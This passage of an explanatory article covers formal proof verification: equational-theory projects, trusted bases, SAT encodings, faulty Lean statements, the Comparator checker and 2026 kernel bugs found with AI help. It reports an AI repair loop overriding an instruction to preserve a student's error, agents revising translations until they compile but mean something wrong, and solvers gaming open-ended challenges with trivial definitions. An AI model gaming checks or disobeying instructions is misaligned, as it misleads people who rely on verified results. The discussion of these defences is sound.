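With its default settings, Prover9 can prove all the consequences of almost any law on the list within a second. Four laws take somewhat longer. But provers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, so contributors wrote software to turn the provers' output into Lean proofs, which Lean then checked.

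### Counterexamples

Magmas with two to four elements were enough to refute most of the false implications. There are about 4.3 billion of these magmas, and testing them took 165 hours of processor time. Bolan and colleagues report that 524 of them refute 13,632,566 implications. That is 98.4% of the false implications, although the paper gives 96.3%.

There are about 3 × 10^17 tables with five elements, too many to test, and random ones obeyed few laws, so contributors looked for tables with more structure. In the Lean community's chat, one contributor, who had studied mathematics ten years earlier, posted a program that tried random quadratic formulas. One example is x ◇ y = 4x² + 4y² + 4y + 2xy, where x and y are numbers from 0 to 4 and the result is replaced by its remainder after division by 5. Here x ◇ x is 10x² + 4x, which leaves the same remainder as −x. Squaring twice with ◇ therefore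 returns x, so the magma obeys law 151, x = (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x).

Linear formulas, x ◇ y = ax + by, were more productive because both sides of a law then become linear expressions, and a program can test the law just by comparing coefficients. One example is x ◇ y = x + 7y, with remainders taken after division by 11. The right side of law 1286, x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), simplifies to 56x + 99y. Since 56 leaves remainder 1 and 99 leaves remainder 0, this equals x, so the law holds. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so law 1286 does not imply x = x ◇ x.

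Greedy constructions can produce infinite counterexamples by filling in a table one entry at a time. Bolan and colleagues use one to show that law 73, x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. They start with four entries: 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3. These entries already break the second law, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) is 2 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 is 3.

We then pick an empty entry a ◇ b and put a new element c in it. If b equals d ◇ a for some d, law 73 requires us to fill in a ◇ c with d. Each new element adds a row and a column, and the process continues forever. The proof has to show that this process never requires two different values for one entry. For law 73, it is enough to also require that no column contains the same element twice and that x ◇ y never equals y. For harder laws, contributors kept adding rules until the conflicts stopped, often testing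 their guesses with a prover.

### The last cases

These methods left some implications unsettled. The NAND table obeys both law 151 and law 1485, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)), so it cannot show that law 1485 does not imply law 151, but a modified version can. Its elements are circular strings of five bits. Each bit of x ◇ y is the NAND of the bit one place to the right in x and the bit one place to the left in y.

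In law 1485, the shifts on x cancel out. One copy of y moves two places to the right and the other moves three places to the left, which is the same position on a circle of five, so the law still holds for each bit. Law 151 fails because 10000 ◇ 10000 = 11111 and 11111 ◇ 11111 = 00000, but the law requires the result to be 10000.

Another new method, which contributors called magma cohomology, starts with a magma that obeys both laws and gives each element a second coordinate. Multiplying two elements adds an adjustable correction to the second coordinate of the product. The first law becomes a system of linear equations for these corrections, and a computer can look for a solution that breaks the second law.

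Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest was showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817. Contributors spent several months on it, combining many of the earlier methods, and the Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

### How contributors worked together

Tao had joined the Polymath Project when Timothy Gowers proposed it in 2009. According to Quanta Magazine, he said at the time that the key was to find problems that would produce simpler sub-problems. The implications between laws fit this well, and they needed little advanced mathematics. More than fifty people took part in the Equational Theories Project, including some without graduate training in mathematics and mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant.

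Organisers posted tasks on GitHub, and contributors claimed them by commenting. A script made sure that only one person held each task. When someone submitted Lean code, other scripts compiled it and ran two additional checkers, lean4checker and lean4lean, while other participants reviewed it. Tao had spent a lot of time managing the tasks of an earlier formalization project by hand.

Ecosyste.ms' *Equational theories project*, a copy of the project's introduction, gives 25 September 2024 as the launch date and distinguishes "proven" from "conjectured" implications. An implication or refutation counted as conjectured if someone had an informal proof that nobody had yet written in Lean. A public dashboard showed how many were resolved, conjectured and unknown. The project's website has tools for browsing the implications and testing finite tables, so a participant could share a counterexample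 as a link.

People could analyse a problem without being able to formalise it. A list of difficult laws in the Lean community's chat archive shows that Tao analysed law 3342 and Daniel Weber formalised the result, while no one had yet formalised Pace Nielsen's analysis of law 3308. Letters beside each law marked the methods that could not work for it.

Contributors could act on ideas quickly. In a thread archived by the Lean community (2024), Tao created a task for testing linear formulas at 01:56 on 6 October. Fifty minutes later, Heather Macbeth posted a Lean proof of one refutation to show others how to write them. By 16 October, three weeks after the launch, only 362 implications remained unknown, but settling them took another six months.

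### Errors and bottlenecks

People made many mistakes with greedy constructions because they overlooked special cases when checking them by hand. Provers and Lean often exposed gaps, some of which required major changes to the rules. Petracci, a participant who wrote a thesis on the project, describes how formalising the proof that law 1516 does not imply law 255 revealed errors in the informal version.

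Contributors also lost time because they lacked experience with provers. To show that law 1518 does not imply law 47, they first built a magma with 232 elements. The smallest counterexamples have only 15, but the first searches with Mace4, a program that looks for finite magmas, could not reach that size. With only the two laws as input, the program ran for more than seven hours without ruling out counterexamples of size 11. After contributors added two facts that follow from law 1518 in finite magmas, it needed less than a second.

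Bolan and colleagues also regret starting with so few maintainers to review code and keep the scripts running. Early design mistakes became hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of free magmas before noticing that Lean's mathematical library already had the concept.

### What AI contributed then, and since

In 2024, some participants hoped that large language models would generate many of the proofs. Publicly available models were much less effective at this than conventional provers, and the project largely stopped using them to generate proofs. Participants also used them to help write the website's tools and to complete lines of Lean code. In one case, ChatGPT produced a candidate set of rewriting rules for law 3523, which contributors verified and used to settle every implication from that law. For most of the difficult implications, Bolan and colleagues found that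 the models produced no useful ideas beyond those people already had.

A small neural network, trained on 60% of the answers, predicted the rest with 99.7% accuracy. When trained on only 1%, it reached 99.3%. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because a network that learns to recognise the 1,496 one-element laws can answer every question about what they imply. An accuracy of 99.7% also means around 66,000 wrong answers among 22 million. Provers could still use such predictions to choose which implications to try first if someone extends the project to longer laws.

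Work on the project's last open question shows that this assessment of language models is now out of date. The project also aimed to determine which laws imply which others in finite magmas. Restricting to finite magmas makes 820 more implications true. By December 2024 the only question left, apart from its mirror image, was whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, in every finite magma. A greedy construction had already given an infinite counterexample.

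In *FINITE*, Tao (2024) opened a discussion on 5 December 2024 of whether every finite magma obeying law 677 also obeys law 255. Douglas McNeil tried changing entries in known examples, without success. Ibrahim Tencer reported that Vampire had searched for 26 hours for an eight-element magma obeying law 677. Mace4, properly configured, can rule out that size in 1.5 seconds. Linear formulas could not give a counterexample either, since the Equational Theories Project's notes contain a proof that every finite linear magma obeying law 677 also obeys law 255.

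On 7 December, Jose Brox posted a Prover9 proof of a special case, and Matthew Bolan and Tao extracted a simple idea from it. Law 677 writes every x as y times something, so multiplying by y on the left reaches every element. In a finite magma, this means that different elements give different products, so we can cancel y on the left. Now suppose that y ◇ x = x for some y. The argument has three steps:

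1. Law 677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x is also y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y).
2. Setting y = x in law 677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Comparing this with the first step and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x.
3. Therefore ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x = y ◇ x = x, which is law 255.

A finite counterexample therefore needs an element x that does not appear in its own column of the table. Nobody could find one, and contributors sometimes obtained false proofs that none exists. They had typed conditions into Prover9 without saying which part of a formula each "for all" covered, so the program proved a different statement.

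The search succeeded on 7 December 2026, exactly two years after that exchange. According to theHigherGeometer's *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026), a blog post by David Roberts, AI helped find a counterexample with 377 elements, and smaller ones soon followed, down to 197. Roberts also credits more than a year of experiments by people who collected magmas obeying law 677. Nobody has to trust the AI for this result, because a program can test law 677 on all 142,129 pairs of elements in the first example and then identify one element that breaks law 255.

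AI has taken on a larger role in related work on semigroups, which are magmas that obey the associative law. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a project that looks, for a given semigroup, for a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow, or proves that no such list exists. Agents based on language models wrote the programs and proofs for all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements, and Lean checked the results. People chose the targets, approved changes and restarted stalled agents, using about 1,100 prompts over three months.

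Bolan and colleagues had suggested studying implications between laws in semigroups. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) does so with two older tools, Vampire and the project's software for turning Vampire's output into Lean proofs.

### Formal proof from the start or at the end

The Equational Theories Project required Lean from the beginning, so it could accept a stranger's result as soon as it passed the checks and a short review. Accepting a result took much more work under the Busy Beaver Challenge's two rules. Lean also caught faulty greedy arguments while the people who wrote them were still working on the problem.

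The requirement was easier to meet here than it would have been for BB(5). A finite table or a chain of rewrites is a certificate that Lean can check with only a few definitions, whereas a decider needs a soundness theorem, which is much harder to prove. The list of questions was also complete before the work began, so nobody had to verify an enumeration like the one in Coq-BB5.

Contributors to both projects could search with any tools they liked. The Busy Beaver Challenge also accepted deciders that nobody had formalised yet, which made experimenting easier. The Equational Theories Project was stricter and kept even Lean extensions out of its main repository to simplify maintenance, so contributors had to translate some proofs by hand.

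Coq-BB5 is more complete in one respect, because it ends in a single theorem that Rocq has checked. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean has checked about 600,000 of the answers, and ordinary programs derive the other 21 million by transitivity and duality. A separate Lean theorem for every answer would take too long to compile. Bolan and colleagues note that a single theorem covering all the answers is possible in principle, but had not written one. A bug in the programs could therefore put a wrong answer into the published results, although the rules are simple enough for someone else to program independently.

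## What must people still check after the computer has accepted a proof?

Once Rocq has accepted Coq-BB5, nobody needs to read its 27,274 lines to find out whether the argument is valid. Readers still need reasons to believe that the theorem is about the real BB(5), and that Rocq and the computer worked correctly. Everything that must be right for this makes up the proof's trusted base:

| Part | What could be wrong | How to check it |
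|---|---|---|
| The theorem, in a file of 121 lines | It might not express BB(5) = 47,176,870 | Read it |
| The definitions in the same file | "Turing machine" or "halts" might have an unintended meaning | Read them and try them on known machines |
| Functional extensionality, the one extra axiom | It might contradict the rest of Rocq's logic | Rely on what logicians know about it, or rewrite the proof without it |
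| Rocq's kernel | It might accept an invalid proof | Study its code, or check the proof with another program |
| Rocq's fast compute engine | It might return a wrong verdict | Repeat the check with the slower engine |
| The compiler, operating system and processor | They might run Rocq incorrectly | Repeat the check on a different computer |

Blanchard and colleagues put the theorem and its definitions in a separate file, with comments for readers who don't know Rocq. The deciders and certificates are elsewhere, because a mistake in them would make the proof fail rather than change what it proves.

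In the paper, a tape is a function that gives the symbol in each cell. Two tapes with the same symbol in every cell are the same tape, but Rocq's basic rules do not let us conclude that the two functions are equal. The axiom of functional extensionality does, which is presumably why the proof uses it.

The BB(5) proof depends more on the compute engine than most formal proofs do, because nearly all its verdicts come from running deciders in Rocq. The deciders are proved sound, but the engine could still run one incorrectly and return "never halts" for a machine that halts.

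Lean makes trust in compiled code easier to notice. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a Lean proof that relies on compiled code lists an extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. External checkers cannot confirm such a proof, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Rocq's list of axioms for Coq-BB5 contains only functional extensionality, so readers have to learn about the compiled-code engine from the documentation. But Coq-BB5 has also passed with the bytecode engine, so a fault in the compiled code alone could not explain why Rocq accepted it.

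The register entry for the proof by mxdys lists two reviewers, the Rocq experts Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann. They agreed that the formal theorem corresponds to BB(5) = 47,176,870, that the proof compiles without problems, and that it relies on only one axiom. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the reviewers also ruled out that the proof exploits a bug in Rocq. Both reviewers later became co-authors of the paper, so they were less independent than journal referees. But anyone can repeat the most important part of their review by reading 121 lines of Rocq code.

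### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The statement that BB(5) = N combines two claims. One is that some five-state machine halts after exactly N steps, and the other is that N is an upper bound. As an invented example, suppose the file contained this definition:

*N is an upper bound if every five-state machine that halts does so within N steps.*

If "every" were replaced with "some", the theorem would still read BB(5) = 47,176,870, but a proof would only need to run the champion. The champion halts after exactly 47,176,870 steps, which proves the first claim. This would also prove the second claim, which would now require only that some machine halts within 47,176,870 steps. The proof could ignore the other 181 million machines, and the kernel would correctly accept it, because every step follows from the definitions.

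The faulty definition would also allow a proof that BB(5) = 107, using the four-state champion with a fifth state that it never enters. Trying to prove something that should be false is therefore a good way to test a definition.

Other mistakes would be found sooner. If the definition of a step moved the head right even when the instruction was to move left, the head would read a blank cell at every step, and a machine that returned to an earlier state would loop forever. No five-state machine could then halt after more than five steps, so the proof that the champion runs for 47,176,870 steps would fail. That proof is a demanding test of the definition of a step, but it can't detect a change from "every" to "some".

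### Results that the kernel did not check

Blanchard and colleagues state two more results about five-state machines as numbered theorems. A machine that halts leaves at most 4,098 ones on the tape and visits at most 12,289 cells, and the champion reaches both maximums.

Rocq's kernel checked neither number. Both come from the published list of machines, so readers also have to trust the OCaml code that printed the list, its compiler, and the programs that did the counting.

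Three independent calculations agreed on 4,098, but Blanchard and colleagues say only that they used the same method for 12,289. Agreement is good evidence against a counting mistake, but if the list omitted a machine, everyone who started from it would miss that machine. Comparing the list's length with the known total of 181,385,789 would probably reveal the omission.

The count of 1s also depends on a convention. The champion halts on a cell that holds 0, where its table has no instruction. Under Radó's rules, the machine still writes a symbol on the halting step, and the total of 4,098 includes a 1 written then. Without it, the total would be 4,097. This convention doesn't affect the theorem about steps, because the halting step counts as one step whatever the machine writes.

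Someone could turn both results into Rocq theorems by making the verified enumeration record these maximums as well. That would require new lemmas, such as one showing that mirroring a machine does not change how many 1s it leaves.

### Three ways to use a large search in a proof

Rocq can run the whole BB(5) search in under an hour, but some searches need years of processor time. For these, mathematicians often use a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. If no such values exist, the solver can produce a certificate of this, which can be confirmed by a checker that has itself been formally proved correct.

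In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether we can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They showed that this is impossible even for the numbers up to 7,825. They wrote the problem as a formula with one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. For the triple 3, 4, 5, one constraint requires at least one of the three variables to be true, and another requires at least one to be false. The proof that no colouring satisfies all the constraints took up about 200 terabytes.

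A verified checker can confirm that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the colouring problem. If the program that wrote the formula had included 3, 4, 6, which is not a Pythagorean triple, the formula might have no solution even if a valid colouring existed. Leaving out a genuine triple would be harmless, because if nothing satisfies the shorter list of constraints, nothing satisfies the full list either.

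For Pythagorean triples, people can easily check the formula's design by eye, and Luís Cruz-Filipe and coauthors later verified the solution in Coq. The empty hexagon problem needs a much more complicated formula. Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to show that any 30 points, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. But they only sketched why their formula expresses the problem.

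Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, supplied the missing argument in Lean. The formula's variables record whether the path through each set of three points, from the first to the second to the third, turns left or right, not their coordinates. Lean checked a proof that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give a solution to the formula. Since the formula has no solution, no such set of points exists.

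To save time, the formula also assumes that the points have a convenient order and position. This is like leaving mirrored machines out of the BB(5) tree, and it needs a proof that every set of points has an equivalent set in that form. The original argument made a small error by assuming that x/y increases counterclockwise through the points, when only the slope y/x does. Subercaseaux and colleagues corrected it, and the result survived. Checking the solver's certificates could not have exposed the error, because the certificates start from the finished formula.

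The solver split the problem into 312,418 parts and used 25,876 hours of processor time. Solving a separate formula, which took 20 seconds, confirmed that the parts covered every case. A verified checker called cake_lpr confirmed each certificate as the solver produced it, which avoided storing hundreds of terabytes. Anyone repeating the check therefore has to run the solver again.

Lean did not check those certificates. Subercaseaux and colleagues added an axiom stating that the formula has no solution, so readers have to trust that cake_lpr checked the same formula that Lean produced. The researchers acknowledge that this connection could be improved. The Lean theorem also covers only half of the result. People establish the other half, that 29 points are not enough, by checking a known example directly.

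| Design | Who or what connects the search to the theorem | What remains to trust, besides the proof tools and the final statement |
|---|---|---|
| BB(5): run the search in the proof assistant | A proof in Rocq | The fast compute engine |
| SAT certificate with a verified checker | People, by reading the encoding | The encoding and the program that writes the formula |
| Empty hexagon: also prove the encoding correct | A proof in Lean | That the checker confirmed this exact formula |

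The BB(5) design leaves people the fewest connections to inspect, but it is practical only if the proof assistant can run the search. The hexagon design provides most of that protection for much larger searches, but it took about 300 hours of expert work in this case.

A verified encoding helps only if people use it. Filip Marić had earlier used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify an encoding of a related problem about convex hexagons. The program derived from it was slow, so Marić wrote a faster version in C++ and compared the code with the verified specification by hand. Marić's theorem also describes convexity in terms of left and right turns, so readers must check that this description matches the geometry. Subercaseaux and colleagues state their theorem with the ordinary definition of convexity from Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib.

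### How often are formal statements wrong?

The definitions for BB(5) are elementary, and experts checked them for only one theorem. AI systems now translate large numbers of statements into Lean, often using advanced definitions from Mathlib.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small an error can be. A standard theorem says that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. A correct formal version says that there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If a translator swaps the order, the statement becomes "for every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because we can choose x = y. Another faulty version omits the requirement that the set is non-empty. This version is false, so anyone who tries to prove it should eventually notice the error. The swapped version is more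 dangerous because a prover can prove it at once.

All three versions compile, which means Lean accepts them as meaningful statements. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured in *Beyond Compilation* how often statements compile but have the wrong meaning. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and search tools, produced 198 translations that compiled, but the judges accepted only 131. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, nearly a quarter of the 227 statements.

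One of these was about a non-empty set of matrices that contains all products and inverses of its members. According to the textbook, such a set must contain the identity matrix. The translator left out the requirement that the matrices have inverses, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0, so that the inverse always has a value. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2.

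Part of the problem came from letting the agent revise its work until it compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. With Lean's error messages as its only aid, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The messages led to many more correct translations, but they also helped turn errors that Lean would have reported into errors that it could not detect.

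Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, using GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements from each model and rejected 54 translations that compiled. A further review by two AI models found that only four of those 54 were translation errors, though Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the overall error rate is unknown. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

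As translations improve, a judge's warnings become less useful. Suppose a fraction e of translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a fraction f of the good ones and accepts a fraction m of the bad ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge wrongly flags 10% of correct translations and misses 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its warnings are correct when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% of translations are wrong. Anyone checking its warnings about a very good translator would therefore spend most of their time on false alarms.

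Other measurements differ widely. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on 823 problems from a classic analysis book. Aristotle produced a complete proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements were correct. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of textbook statements, a majority of human reviewers accepted 47 of the 53 Aristotle translations that compiled. The rate of correct translations evidently depends on the problems and on who judges the translations.

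Translating a proof into Lean can be especially error-prone when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. Experts found that the system had changed the meaning of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps, but of 22 out of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the translation, and the system's repair loop then corrected the student's error, despite an instruction to preserve it.

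### Misstated conjectures

An open conjecture has no known proof that could help expose an error in its formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, led by Google DeepMind, which includes some problems from the busy beaver project. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating the mathematics into Lean, and others came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the original texts.

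An audit of 100 statements about solved problems and supporting facts found at least 14 that did not match their intended meaning. Seven differed slightly but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could give a prover credit for proving less than was intended, but even an error rate of a few percent matters when someone announces the solution of a famous problem.

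A well-known case is problem 124 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on a formal version from this collection, and it found a complete Lean proof. Soon after, in the Lean community's chat, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that someone familiar with Erdős's problems first needed to confirm the statement (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*).

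The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The larger problem was that Erdős had stated the question in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them, which made those versions follow from a known result. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* explains that the AI had solved a weaker variant than the one Erdős intended. The proof was valid and answered the question as stated in those two papers, so comparing the Lean statement with either of them would not have revealed the missing condition.

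Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 exposed a similar omission. The question was whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If one such power divides f(n) for every n, the answer is trivially no. The corrected version excludes that case and adds two conditions on k.

The collection's maintainers now check for faulty statements in several ways. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. More than a third of the statements are tests or basic facts about definitions, and nearly all of these have proofs. AI provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the conjectures, and people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes similar checks on 200 Lean statements of research problems. One AI reviewer compared each statement with its source, and another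 looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. After 22 statements were repaired, the reviewers found no problem with 139 and only minor problems with the other 61.

Reviewing a statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can adjust the statement to fit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the six-dimensional sphere. For a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used the collection's statement and changed only technical details such as notation.

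### Comparing a proof with a fixed statement

Even a carefully reviewed statement offers little protection if the person or AI supplying the proof can change it. A submitted file might redefine "halts" and then prove a theorem that looks exactly like the original. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and lists increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds |
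|---|---|
| Two blue check marks in the editor | Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of this statement |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra axioms that the theorem depends on |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which can expose code that bypassed it |
| Comparator | Compares the theorem with a separate, trusted statement and isolates the submitted code |

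Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, explains how the strictest check works. A person first writes a challenge file containing the statement, with a placeholder instead of a proof. The submitter provides a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the computer.
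2. It exports the results and checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, are the same in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
4. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and optionally through a second kernel called nanoda.

The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. Users also should not compile the solution before using Comparator, because the solution's code could secretly alter the challenge file. They still have to trust the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and at least one of the kernels. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that a kernel bug fixed in July 2026 did not affect this procedure.

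SafeVerify, another tool, compares two compiled files. According to Reservoir, it checks that the second file contains the required theorems and uses only the standard axioms, but users need a separate sandbox to protect against code that runs during compilation.

In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (December 2025) urged people to adopt tools like Comparator because AI systems increasingly supply proofs of statements that someone else has chosen. Benchmarks have since begun to work this way. According to Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a problem in that benchmark counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdos* fixes each conjecture in Lean and requires a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Under that rule, a careless Lean statement can make a hard problem easy, either because the statement is trivially true or because it is false.

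Comparator guarantees that the proof matches the challenge file, but a person still has to check that the challenge file is right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of formal proofs that keeps these two checks separate. Comparator checks the proof against the formal statement, and an AI-assisted review compares that statement with a description in ordinary language.

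Some challenges also leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge about whether a conjecture is true might leave a blank X and require a proof that the conjecture holds if and only if X does. The solver is meant to fill in "true" or "false", but can instead define X as the conjecture itself, and the proof then takes one line. The types match, the axioms are standard and the kernel accepts the proof, so Comparator accepts it too. Reservoir therefore tells users to have a person or another program check every answer of this kind.

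## How reliable are proof checkers now that AI searches them for bugs?

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and a single one can make every statement provable. For example, if Rocq accepted a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 47,176,763 and adding 107 would give 107 = 47,176,870. Combined with the real theorem that BB(5) = 47,176,870, this means Rocq would accept a proof that BB(5) = 107.

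The false statement need not be about numbers. Suppose a statement S and its opposite, "not S", both have proofs. Then "S or T" has a proof for any statement T, because S alone makes it true. But "not S" rules out S, so T has a proof as well.

A soundness bug in a proof checker affects only the proofs that trigger it, and people writing honest proofs rarely do that by accident. Anyone can also rerun old proofs through the repaired checker. The danger grows when a person or program searches for anything the checker will accept.

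### The record before 2026

Before people used AI to search for bugs, they found about one soundness bug a year in Rocq. *Lean4Lean* (2024) attributes Rocq's problems to the many interacting features in its kernel. Lean's designers chose simpler foundations and encouraged others to write separate checkers, partly to avoid the same problems. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history, but work on a formal proof about the kernel of Lean 4, the current version, revealed one.

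A clean record like Lean 3's is strong evidence of reliability only if people have searched thoroughly for bugs. Few people know a kernel's code well enough to do that, and until recently they had little reason to spend months on it.

### What AI found in 2026

AI models have made it much easier to search proof checkers for bugs. Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search Rocq and Lean. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a short spike of bugs that year in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

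In April, *log who watches the watchers* on kirancodes.me reported a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in Lean's runtime. The runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs while they run, is separate from the kernel, but the kernel and several other checkers depend on code of this kind.

The first of two kernel fixes in July came out on the 22nd. According to The Lean Language Reference, Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Malicious code could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had more direct ways to do this. Comparator's sandbox therefore protected against the attack.

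The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture with no unfinished steps. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's standard false statement, and reported the bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, says the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug worked even against Comparator.

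The bug was in how the kernel handles nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. It is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into simpler ones, and in some cases the translation dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake. Lean's logic forbids the problematic definition, but the kernel failed to enforce the rule.

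Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found more programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six code changes. Ordinary Lean files could not trigger these mistakes or the Collatz bug, because Lean checks a definition before passing it to the kernel. Triggering them required metaprogramming, which means writing code that builds definitions and can pass them directly to the kernel.

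Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand and skip the earlier check. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

September's fault was outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. Lean's low-level string-slicing function, `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, could give a different result when compiled than its definition requires. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean's editor marking a very short, invalid proof of the theorem as correct. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch after five days.

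A careful reader would have caught this false proof, because its list of axioms contained the kind of extra entry that marks reliance on compiled code. The episode also somewhat supports the concern about the fast compute engine behind Coq-BB5, though that proof has also passed checking without compiled code and now has a second version in Lean.

### What a second checker adds

Running an exported proof through a second checker helps only to the extent that the two have different faults.

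Suppose that someone who searches hard has a probability p of finding a usable bug in any one checker. Let s be the probability that a bug found in one checker also works in the other. If it doesn't, the searcher needs a separate bug in the other checker, which again has probability p. The probability of getting a false proof past both is then

p × (s + (1 − s) × p).

For p = 10%, an invented figure, this gives:

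| Relation between the two checkers | s | Chance of getting past both |
|---|---|---|
| No bugs in common | 0 | 1% |
| About a third of bugs in common | 0.35 | 4.2% |
| One is a copy of the other | 1 | 10% |

The second checker cuts the risk of error by a factor of ten if its faults are independent of the first checker's. Running a copy of the first checker, even repeatedly, does not reduce the risk.

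The events of July and August give a rough idea of s for Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's rules that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the Collatz bug, and according to de Moura it caught all the mistakes that Selsam's search found. If we count the six repairs as six bugs, there were seven bugs in total, and nanoda shared none of them. If s were 35%, the chance of that would be only about 5%. So the two checkers probably don't share most of their bugs, but seven cases are too few to rule out the middle row of the table.

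lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker, is a poorer partner for the official kernel. It did have the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types was a port of the official one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the program derives from the kernel's code and probably shares some of its mistakes. (Carneiro's project has another purpose, a formal proof that the checker is correct, and de Moura says that completing the part about inductive types would have exposed the bug.)

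### Two bugs in one proof

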